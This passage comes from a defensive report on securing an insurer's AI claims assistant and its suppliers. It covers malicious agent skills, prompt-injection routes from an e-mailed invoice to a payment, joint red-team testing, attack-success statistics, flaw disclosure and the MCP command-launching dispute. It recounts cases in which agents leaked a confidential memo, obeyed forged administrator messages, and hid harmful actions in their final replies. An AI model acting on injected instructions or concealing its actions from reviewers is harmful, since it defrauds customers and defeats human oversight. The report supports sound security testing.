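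Somebody also needs to watch for takedowns, since removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove copies already installed. In July a malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh had more than 1.7 million recorded installations, though attackers may have inflated the count. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories. If the medical-bill skill proved malicious, the team would have to delete it, replace any keys it could have reached and check whether it had altered the agent's standing instructions.

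For a job this narrow, the insurer might do better to write its own skill. It would then not have to trust an unknown publisher, though it would still need to test the skill.

### Checking a marketplace's own review

An insurer that uses many skills may want to know how well the marketplace reviews them. Air Security tested this by taking control of strangers' agents, which the insurer has no right to do. Holzbauer and colleagues found a much safer way to test one weakness. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them, so if an author renames their GitHub account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a malicious skill at the old address.

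The researchers registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names. They did not create the repositories, so existing links kept working and nobody received a changed skill. They found seven vulnerable repositories, which supplied 121 skills. They told the marketplaces and kept the account names so that no attacker could take them.

To test the review itself, the insurer should ask the marketplace for a private listing or a test copy of its submission system. The team can then submit pairs of harmless skills that are identical except that one has a feature the review should catch, such as an undeclared script that writes a marker file or an instruction to send a dummy key to an address the team controls. The review succeeds if it rejects the skill with the feature and approves the other, since rejecting both wouldn't show that it had detected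 the feature. The team can also submit a clean skill, wait for approval, then add the marker script in an update to see whether the marketplace reviews it again.

If the marketplace refuses, the team can still work from public information. It can check how many skills on a published list of confirmed malicious skills remain available, and for how long, without installing any. It can also read the rules on new accounts and updates. It should not put even a harmless test skill on the public site without permission, because other people's agents might install it and the site's reviewers would waste time on it.

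### Stricter entry rules

Reviewing every submission by hand would be expensive. Of the skills on ClawHub in June, Xiong and Zhang counted 26,229 created in March alone. Checking them at ten minutes each would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a month's work for 27 full-time reviewers. In the invented example, automatically rejecting every flagged skill would turn away 2,970 harmless ones. A hobbyist who has written one free skill may give up after a rejection, while a company can appeal and wait.

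Verified identities would make it harder to imitate a known publisher, and Li and colleagues think the current format could support signed skills. Requiring them would burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who have no company documents to show. An attacker who takes over a verified account would also benefit from its reputation.

A limit on how many skills a new account may publish looks like a better first step. In Pandey's sample, the median publisher had one skill, and only 19 of 2,392 publishers had more than twenty. Such a limit would hardly affect small publishers, but whoever ran the ClawHub account with 677 malicious skills would have needed many more accounts or much more time. Marketplaces could reserve human review for skills with risky combinations of capabilities. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read credentials and send data over the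 network, few enough for people to read.

ClawHub has changed since the campaign. Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack* reports that within days, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to flag skills. By the end of May, according to Koc and colleagues, submissions went through automated scanning and received a verdict before they appeared in the catalogue, but signing was still a proposal. In October, Pandey and colleagues found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication.

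The two accounts may describe the same system, because a marketplace can scan every skill without blocking any. Koc's data include 25,504 public skills with a suspicious verdict, so the verdict often serves as a warning label. ClawHub has also become harder for outsiders to check. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of skill files went offline and user comments disappeared during their study. Before relying on a "clean" label, the insurer should ask the marketplace which version it scanned, what the scanner looked for and whether a bad result would have stopped publication.

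## Testing the assembled system with its suppliers

Once the insurer connects the claims assistant's twelve components, the assistant may pay a stranger even if every component has passed its own tests. Those tests might show that the payment server rejects bad keys, the e-mail server sends only from the insurer's address, and the model rarely follows instructions in hidden text.

### Why sound components fail together

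One component's output can become another's instruction. For example, the mail provider stores a hotel invoice as text, the model turns a sentence in it into a payment request, and the payment server carries out the request. The mail provider tests for malware and the payment processor tests for malformed requests, so neither has a reason to test whether a sentence in an invoice can become a well-formed payment request.

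Permissions can also combine to defeat a safeguard. Suppose the processor accepts a new payee once somebody replies to a confirmation message at the insurer's claims address. That precaution is sensible when clerks request payments in one system and read e-mail in another. But the assistant can request payments, read the claims mailbox and send replies, so it can confirm its own payee. Each server's permissions would look reasonable in a separate test report.

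Checks get missed when each party relies on another to make them. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on Clawith, an open-source platform where a company's agents can message one another. One agent, Morty, served a group chat. Another, Meeseeks, was private and held a memo, marked for management only, on merger negotiations. Promptfoo, an automated attack tool, posed as an ordinary group member. It could send Morty five messages and had no way to contact Meeseeks.

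Morty refused at first. In the fourth message the attacker claimed that the project lead had given approval, and Morty accepted this without checking. In the fifth, the attacker told Morty to contact Meeseeks directly. Morty's request didn't mention who wanted the figures or that access had been disputed. Meeseeks returned all three secret values, and Morty posted them in the group. Testing either agent alone would have missed this leak, because ordinary members couldn't reach Meeseeks and Morty had no memo to leak. This was a single run with one model behind both agents, so it shows that this route can work but not how often.

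In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) combines three flaws to hijack payments on Coralos, a server that coordinates agents and their payments. The server accepts marketplace descriptions without verifying them, puts agents' secret keys in web addresses that end up in its logs, and takes the payment destination from an untrusted source. Louck counts 33 flaws across three platforms, but that total includes the combined attack as a separate flaw, and Louck identified some of the others by reading code, without testing them in a live attack.

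Whether the agent acted on a poisoned description depended on the model. In 1,440 trials with eight models, several cheaper ones acted on it 99–100% of the time and three others never did. These are older models, and Louck tested the platforms' default settings, which have no list of permitted payment destinations. An insurer with such a list would block the redirected payment whichever model it used.

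Some combinations fail only when requests overlap, so a test that sends one request at a time would miss the failure. In Louck's test of a payment budget, a single copy of the server program never spent the same money twice. Two copies running at the same time double-spent in 30% of trials when the gap between checking the budget and recording the payment was a tenth of a millisecond, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests.

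### One path from e-mail to payment

The insurer's top-ranked path runs from a customer's e-mail to a payment. Suppose an attacker claims £480 for a cancelled flight and attaches an invoice with hidden text that directs the refund to an account in another name. The insurer requires a clerk's approval only above £500.

| Step | Check that works | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mail provider accepts the e-mail | Scan for malware and forged senders | The insurer assumes that scanned mail is safe for the assistant to read |
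| The agent framework adds the invoice's text to the model's input | Record of which file the text came from | The framework's developers assume that the model will treat the text as evidence only |
| The model writes a payment request | Training against injection | The model developer assumes that the deployer checks any action that moves money |
| The gateway passes the request on | Check of the insurer's key | The insurer assumes that somebody has filtered the content |
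| The framework calls the payment server | Check that the account number and amount have the right format | The framework's developers assume that a well-formed request is an authorised one |
| The processor pays | Check of the key and the spending limit | The processor assumes that the insurer has matched the payee to the customer |
| A clerk reviews the day's claims | Reading of the assistant's summaries | The clerk assumes that the summary names the account that received the money |

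An agent's final reply can hide a harmful action, so the clerk's assumption is weak. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final reply also met the organisers' tests for hiding it. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met those tests about 24% of the time. A clerk who read only summaries would have missed the hidden actions, so the review should show the payee from the processor's record.

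No one on this route is obviously careless. The same was true of EchoLeak, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites among its reasons for assessing agents as whole systems. The easiest repair is probably to have the payment server compare the payee's name with the policyholder's. The server must get the policyholder's name from the insurer's records, because a name supplied by the model could come from the attacker's invoice.

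### Running the joint test

The insurer and its suppliers first agree on one scenario, within the rules of engagement they have already signed. The scenario specifies the starting point (an e-mail from an outsider), the harm (an accepted payment to an account that isn't the claimant's) and the evidence needed to show that the harm occurred. The processor's test ledger is the best evidence, because the assistant's output may describe a payment that never happened, and an attack tool may count a cooperative reply as a success.

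One coordinator, normally from the insurer, starts and stops the runs and keeps the only complete timeline. Each supplier searches its own logs for the agreed test accounts, times and markers, and sends the coordinator only the matching entries, because the raw logs contain other customers' data and can't be handed over. The model developer sees the prompts and the processor sees the payment requests, but neither needs to see the other's records. The parties should synchronise their clocks beforehand, since a difference of a few seconds can make a payment appear to come before the request that caused it.

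The team puts a unique marker in each e-mail and follows it through the mailbox, the extracted text, the model's input, the gateway's log and the payment request. A model may drop the marker when it paraphrases the invoice, so each e-mail should also name a different test account. The account number is a more reliable trace because the payment can't go through if the number changes.

The team then runs the scenario with every defence on, as they would be for customers, and repeats it in the private copy and test accounts with defences off. If nothing gets through in either setting, the test reveals little about the defences, because the attacks were too weak to need stopping. In Zhou and colleagues' other case, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent, Letta Code, to extract a secret key, and a search of all ten replies found no leak. It is unclear whether the agent was secure against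 that attack or Promptfoo failed to try a message that would have worked.

When an attack succeeds, the team replays it to find the cause. It first sends the model's recorded payment request directly to the payment server. If the server pays, the server itself fails to reject bad payees. The team can then work backwards, replacing the gateway, the filter and the model with recorded outputs one at a time.

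Each replay involving the model needs several runs. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same models, even those against the Claude and GPT families worked only about half the time or somewhat more. One failed run doesn't show that a component is safe, because an attack that works half the time also fails half the time. It would fail five runs in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The team should also replay two claims at the same moment to catch faults like the double payment.

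### Three ways to involve suppliers

A full joint test is expensive, and the insurer can learn some of what it would reveal for less money. The costs below are rough guesses for a company of the insurer's size.

| Form | Cost | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Half a day for one person from each supplier | Checks that everyone has left to somebody else, and whom to call in an emergency | Whether any attack works |
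| Pairwise test | About a week for each pair | Whether one component's output can misuse the next, with a fairly clear cause | Routes that need three components, such as the payee that the assistant confirms itself |
| Full joint test | Two or three months to arrange and a week to run | Whether an attack ends in a payment, and who notices | Rare successes, since suppliers will allow only so many attempts |

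The insurer should start with the discussion. Reading the payment path aloud and asking who checks the payee may reveal within minutes that the processor thought the insurer did. Testing all 66 pairs at a week each would take more than a year, so pairwise tests should cover only neighbours on the highest-ranked paths, beginning with the model and the payment server. The full joint test is worth running on the payment path before launch and after a major change.

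### Joint exercises so far

The US Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies, held two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in June, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, hosted the second in September. Officials and company specialists talked through simulated incidents, and the second exercise was set at a financial firm. The exercises led to a playbook in January 2025 on what information companies and agencies should share when someone attacks an AI system. They tested contacts and information sharing rather than technical defences, because nobody attacked a running product.

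The international network of AI safety institutes published results from a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the part on hacking ability. The main lessons were about method, including how much small differences in settings affect results and why testers must read an agent's steps as well as its final answer. The participants were government evaluators comparing methods, and none supplied parts of a common product.

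Among 2026 exercises, the recurring competition in which Dziemian and colleagues collected their data involves the most suppliers. Reflection, an AI company, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with the UK and US government institutes and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, these developers are rivals, not members of a single supply chain. Reflection and other AI developers also sponsored a three-week public bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but it made that claim as a sponsor, while the bounty was still under way.

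A smaller test came closer to a live product. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers gave the model a description and a simulation of an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office, then let it attack the real machine. The model forged details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the vending agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

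None of this work tested a complete commercial chain with all its suppliers taking part. Companies may have done so privately, but no public exercise shows what happens when a deployer, a model developer, a payment processor and a small tool developer test one product together. The procedure above combines practices that people have tested separately, so its overall cost and benefits are unknown.

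### What the competitions found

The public competitions test only how models respond to hostile text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a challenge in March and April 2025 that tested 22 models with simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues' later competition added coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen, but its tools and web pages were also simulated, so neither competition tested whether a real payment processor would refuse an agent's request.

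Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes even the most resistant model look much weaker. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario tested on those models. For an insurer with one valuable payment path, the count of broken scenarios is arguably more important, because an attacker needs only one message that works.

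Attacks also transfer between models, but unevenly. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models in the competition. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of messages, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If the insurer's model and its backup share such a weakness, switching to the backup during an attack would not help.

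An injection's success can also depend on the kind of agent. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as e-mail and shopping, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer and 2.5% against coding agents. The claims assistant belongs to the first group. Participants' uneven effort makes these differences, like those between models, less certain.

### Automated attackers and human testers

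Until recently, people were clearly better attackers than automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, a method Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text, let through about 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of attacks that an automated search had adapted to it. In a separate contest with over 500 people, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

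Automated attackers have improved greatly since then. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacking and defending models learn by competing with each other. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the 2025 competition, and it found successful attacks in far more of them than the human participants had.

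OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in under 4% of attempts, and the old human attacks no longer worked at all. These results are OpenAI's account of its own product. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

Results from Google DeepMind support that suspicion in general, but the team did not test GPT-5.6. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that runs eight teams of two agents. The agents try up to 320 injections in all, read a table of the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. In each of 100 synthetic scenarios, the agents had to make a model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. In one scenario, they had to make a model that was booking a tutoring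 session record somebody's blood pressure.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each target gave way was:

| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon failed a third of the new scenarios, even though it is among the models on which old competition attacks now work less than 1% of the time. Weaker attacking models did much worse, beating Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

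The 34% doesn't measure the insurer's own risk. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and the unwanted actions were harmless, so a model that would refuse to steal money might still have complied. The attackers could also see how each attempt had gone. In a separate trial with Google's outside defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two trials differed in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to the defences, but the second is closer to what an outsider would face.

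Automated attackers do much better with access to the model they are attacking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Kurakin and colleagues found that a mid-strength attacker beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 39% of scenarios when it could read the model's reasoning and 27% when the reasoning was hidden. The insurer therefore has a practical reason to involve its model developer, who can permit thousands of attempts and share logs that outsiders don't see.

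In both the OpenAI and the Google experiments, researchers still chose where the attacker could place its text and what it should achieve. GPT-Red could not have discovered that the claims assistant can confirm its own payee unless somebody had first thought of that goal. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that their model misses.

Some tools now automate more of the setup. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent from their company, Dreadnode, that turns a goal written in plain language into a series of attacks, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They claim that it cuts weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. Their case study covers only that model, with no supply chain around it. For the claims assistant, it makes sense for people to draw the paths and question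 the suppliers, while programs write the hundreds of variations that each path needs.

### How many failures are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that 300 failures leave plausible, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

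With no success in 300 tries, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate is about 1%, as in the test of tool descriptions. That can still be too high, because an attacker can send 100 e-mails in an afternoon, and at 1% per try the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a success, and the chance that at least one of 100 e-mails succeeds would then be up to about 10%.

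These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which is seldom true in a real test. Suppose the team writes ten e-mails and runs each one 30 times. If success depends mostly on the wording, the 300 runs reveal little about how other e-mails would perform. In the extreme case, where each e-mail either always works or never does, the sample size is ten and the upper limit is 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The team should therefore write more e-mails and repeat each one less often.

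The assumption also fails when attackers learn from their successes. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies and succeeded in about 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the program could add each successful attack to its list and use it in later scenarios, the success rate rose to 95%.

Whether success is counted per scenario or per attempt can change a result more than the attack does. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Against Agent* that their automated attacker beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.9% of competition scenarios, using about ten queries for each. Human attackers had succeeded against that model in 1.0% of attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, so much of the apparent gap comes from comparing scenarios with attempts.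 The automated attacker still looks stronger than the average human participant, but its three published percentages match 9, 13 and 16 out of 21, which suggests a small sample.

Combining defences raises a similar problem. Suppose the model developer and the gateway each supply a filter that misses 10% of hostile e-mails. If the misses are independent, both filters miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. If they miss the same e-mails, both miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, the joint rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second filter also misses. If the second filter catches only half of them, 5% get through.

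Suppliers may train their filters on the same public attacks, so the insurer shouldn't assume that the filters fail independently. Neither supplier can measure the overlap alone, but the insurer can by sending the same 200 hostile e-mails through both filters. If each filter misses 20 e-mails and 14 of them are the same, 7% get through both, compared with the 1% expected if the filters failed independently.

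### Red teaming as a show

In 2024 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red teaming of generative AI was partly security theatre. They found that companies used the term for exercises that differed widely in aims, access and effort, and often disclosed too little for anyone to judge the result. For example, a company can announce that experts attacked its product for weeks without saying what would have counted as a failure.

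The criticism is largely right about how companies report results. Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences, a published attack success rate near zero rose above 90% under stronger attacks, with no change to the defence. Even a detailed paper can leave results unexplained. Two tables by Kurakin and colleagues give 11% and 17% for how often Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted what appears to be the same attacker under the same conditions. The difference may come from a second run or an error, and only records of the individual runs could show which.

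A single success rate also leaves out the attacks that nobody tried. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that testers should look for substantially different attacks and report how much they covered, because a program rewarded for each success may keep finding near-copies of the same attack. A list of twelve attack paths with three marked "not tested" would be more useful to the insurer than a high success rate alone.

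None of this makes red teaming worthless. One accepted payment to the wrong account proves that the path works, whatever the standard of the report. Standards matter most for a clean result, which is also the kind that companies like to publish. For an outsider to check it, the report would need at least the following, shown here with invented entries for the payment path:

| What the report states | Entry for the claims assistant |
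|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Every component's version, the system prompt, the saved tool descriptions and the date |
| Success condition, fixed beforehand | The processor's test ledger shows an accepted payment to an account other than the claimant's |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Could send e-mail and read replies, but had not seen the system prompt |
| Effort | 100 different e-mails, three runs of each, two testers for eight days |
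| Result and unit of counting | 2 successes in 300 runs, from 2 of the 100 e-mails |
| Defences | All on; with the gateway's filter off, 31 successes in 300 runs |
| Who checked the outcome | The processor's staff, who had not seen the attack tool's own scores |
| Failed and discarded runs | 14 runs never reached the model, and the team repeated them |
| Parts not tested | The processor's live fraud screening and the e-mail developer's own server |
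| Interests | The insurer paid the testers, and the model developer read a draft |

The attack messages are harder to publish, because a reader could use them against other companies. Dziemian and colleagues publicly released their test environment and 95 attacks on an open model, all of which had failed against every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the UK and US institutes received the full set. The insurer could similarly give each supplier the messages that affect its component and leave the complete set with an outside tester, who could rerun them if anyone disputed the result.

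## Reporting flaws, getting them fixed and testing again

In the insurer's joint test, two of the 100 e-mails each caused one payment to an account that wasn't the claimant's. The team now has to find out why, tell the suppliers who can fix the cause, and check that the fixes work.

### From a wrong payment to a fault

The team first tries to reproduce the failure by restoring the versions and settings from the test and sending each of the two e-mails 50 more times. Suppose the first e-mail causes a wrong payment 20 times and the second never does. The first is then ready to report, but the second stays on the list because its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

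The team then looks for the smallest set of components that still produces the wrong payment by removing components or replacing them with stand-ins, one at a time. Suppose the payment still goes through without web search, the vector database, the index, the embedding model, the marketplace skill and the e-mail-sending server. It also goes through when the agent framework calls the model directly instead of through the gateway. That leaves the mailbox, the framework, the model, the cloud platform the model runs on, and the payment server.

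Each removal needs several runs, as each replay did. Ten are enough for an attack that works 40% of the time, since the chance that all ten fail is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 runs to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

A component can be necessary to the attack without being at fault. The attack needs the mailbox, for instance, but the insurer can't stop accepting e-mail. The team therefore asks what each party could change, and whether the change would close the path or only make a loss less likely:

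| Party | Possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | A clerk approves every new payee | Prevents most losses from today, at the cost of the clerk's time |
| Payment processor | Refuse a payee whose name doesn't match the insurer's record of the customer | Closes the path to accounts in other names |
| Framework's developers | Flag any account number that came from an attachment | Helps every deployer that acts on the flag |
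| Model developer | Train the model on similar e-mails | Lowers the success rate |

The processor's check works however the attacker words the e-mail, so it is the fix to press for. Training the model better is still worthwhile, because the same weakness could cause harm that no payment check would catch.

### Telling several suppliers

The insurer first protects its own customers by having a clerk approve new payees from that day. It then writes to the processor and the framework's developers, and soon afterwards to the model developer. If the framework is open source, its developers should prepare their change in private and publish it on the agreed date, because anyone could work out the attack from a public change to the code. The attack would still succeed wherever the processor had not yet added its check.

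Each supplier needs evidence about its own component. The processor gets the payment request and the ledger entry, the framework's developers get the sequence of tool calls, and the model developer gets the e-mail and the rate of 20 in 50. All three also get the same short summary, the component versions, the names of the other recipients and a proposed publication date.

The MCP project has a similar arrangement for its official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP applications. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, reports go privately through GitHub to the maintainers of the affected SDK, who check whether SDKs for other programming languages have the same flaw so that the fixes and notices can come out together. The project's Security Interest Group helps people who have filed a report but can't find the right maintainer.

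CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting a supplier. Google's Project Zero gives suppliers 90 days. When a flaw involves several suppliers, publication tends to wait for the slowest one. Hugging Face alone took six weeks to repair diffusers, and 49 of the 68 vulnerabilities in Padilla's survey were still under embargo when the survey was published. The insurer could propose 90 days, with earlier publication if somebody exploits the flaw or the details leak. It could also propose one extension for a supplier that can show a working draft of its fix.

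The agreement should also cover what the supplier will tell users. In *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Poireault (2026) reports a warning from the company Pillar Security that OpenCode had fixed a critical flaw without announcing it. The flaw allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. A supplier may keep quiet to avoid alerting attackers, but attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and users who think the update is routine may put it off for weeks.

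### Flaws that belong to no single product

Most public flaws receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. A CVE record normally names a product and the affected versions, but the wrong payment has no obvious product to name. The processor can reply that its server paid a well-formed request with a valid key, and the model developer can reply that models sometimes follow hidden instructions. EchoLeak was easier to assign a CVE because Microsoft ran nearly every component, so it could accept the whole chain as a flaw in Copilot. If another company had run the Teams service, each company could have blamed the other.

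Under the programme's rules, a flaw in a shared library or protocol generally gets a single number if nobody can use it safely. If safe use is possible, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own number. One design can therefore lead to a dozen records, none of which mentions the design.

Bug bounties, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually cover only the company's own products. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded the content of a model's answers unless the problem also had a verifiable security impact on one of its services. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 pays for cases in which an attacker makes a Google product act against a user's account or data, but not for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty that covers hijacked agents if the attack works at least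 half the time. The insurer's e-mail works 40% of the time, which is often enough to be useful to a thief, but it wouldn't qualify because its success rate is too low and the hijacked agent isn't OpenAI's product.

Microsoft has gone further than most. In December 2025 it announced that a critical flaw with a direct, demonstrable effect on its online services qualifies for a reward even if the faulty code belongs to another company or an open-source project. People who find such a flaw no longer have to work out whose code is at fault before reporting it. The offer covers only flaws that affect Microsoft's online services, so it wouldn't help with a payment that goes wrong between two other companies.

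Two cases at CERT/CC show which AI flaws suit the existing procedure. The first was LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors from several makers that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a language model's answers. The security company Trail of Bits and CERT/CC spent about four months coordinating with the major makers before publishing the flaw in January 2024. There were many suppliers, but each could check its own chips and change its own software.

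The second case, in April 2025, concerned two jailbreaks that worked on chat services from rival developers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC could notify all the developers at once, which would have been hard for a single finder. But it could not give users a fixed version to install, and it reported only that the developers might have changed their services. This left no clear way for outsiders to confirm that the jailbreaks had stopped working.

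*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and co-authors, March 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with broad scopes and legal protection for researchers, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The case for the centre is strong where attacks transfer between models, as many did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. But a central store of attacks that still work would be a tempting target, and somebody would have to pay for sorting the reports.

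Their proposal is mainly about general-purpose models. A report on a flaw like the insurer's would also need to list the components, the part each one played and the result of removing it.

### The MCP command-launching dispute

In April 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether part of MCP's design was a vulnerability. The disputed part concerns tool servers that run on the same machine as the application and exchange text with it through the server's standard input and output, or *stdio*. To start such a server, the application gives an SDK a command and its arguments, usually from a settings file, and the SDK runs the command.

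According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that lets users add their own stdio server. Any command the researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the tool. They got an error message because no MCP server had started, but only after the command had run. They first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher uses, and then traced the behaviour to MCP's official code. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a direct route from configuration to command execution in every official MCP SDK, whatever the programming language.

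According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January and published 98 days later, on 15 April. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour a critical, systemic flaw that any developer building on the SDKs inherits. OX says it repeatedly recommended fixing it at the source, and that Anthropic declined but did not object to publication.

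Anthropic told OX that it believed the design "does represent a secure default", and that it did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Other developers replied similarly. LangChain considered application authors responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of the FastMCP library pointed out that stdio starts a program by design, and the developers of the coding tool Cursor replied that the user must accept any change to the settings.

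Anthropic's argument from permission works reasonably well for a coding assistant on a programmer's own computer. The words "file change" fit that setting, where a hidden instruction tries to add a server to the settings file and the programmer can refuse. OX's headline findings include attacks without any click on both Windsurf and Cursor, but its Q&A names Windsurf as the only coding tool that needed no interaction. However, permission gives less protection than it seems to, because a user may approve a change without understanding what it will run.

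The argument fails for a shared web service, because the person entering the command may be an attacker and the machine belongs to somebody else, who hasn't given permission. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes products that accepted commands without a login, and one, Bisheng, that required a login but let anyone register. In two others, DocsGPT and Letta, the settings page offered only remote servers, but the software behind it still accepted requests to start a local one.

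**Testing OX's claims.** OX's advisory has entries for 17 products, three of them unnamed. Twelve have CVE numbers, including the LiteLLM gateway, and two named products, LangFlow and Letta, have none. A CVE number identifies a reported flaw and doesn't prove that a second party reproduced it, so a supplier's repair is better evidence. The larger figures need more care:

| OX's figure | What it counts | How far it goes |
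|---|---|---|
| 6 live services | Services on which OX ran commands | Direct evidence, though from OX alone |
| 12 numbered products | Reported flaws with identifiers | Good evidence of separate faults, strongest where the supplier issued a fix |
| 7,374 public servers | Installations that OX found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | Shows exposure, without an attack on each one |
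| Up to 200,000 instances | OX's estimate of all vulnerable installations | An upper estimate, about 27 times the number found |
| 150 million downloads | Copies of packages fetched | Doesn't count machines or vulnerable uses |

It is also less certain that all 7,374 are vulnerable than some accounts suggest. The flyingpenguin blog calls them confirmed as vulnerable, while OX's own summary calls them publicly accessible. An application that starts one fixed command from a file only its engineers can edit doesn't have this flaw, even if it uses the same SDK. Smimite audited an MCP server after reading the advisory and found the headline broader than the technical finding, which concerns applications that let untrusted people influence the command.

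Both sides are partly right. Stdio is meant to start programs, and an SDK can't tell whether a program is a real MCP server until it has started it. The flaws in the individual products came from letting strangers choose the program. But when a dozen development teams make the same dangerous mistake with one library, its makers have good reason to change the default. PyTorch's developers changed the default for pickled models, even though careful users could already avoid the danger.

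OX proposes two changes to the SDKs. One is a list of permitted commands, but OX got past such lists in both Upsonic and Flowise because some permitted programs accept arguments that make them run something else. The other is to run only programs declared in advance in a manifest, which would be stronger than a list if attackers couldn't edit the manifest. A more modest change would be for the SDK to refuse commands from outside the program's own code unless the developer turned on a setting whose name made the danger clear. Some developers would turn it on without thinking, but a reviewer could at least search for it.

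### What has changed since April

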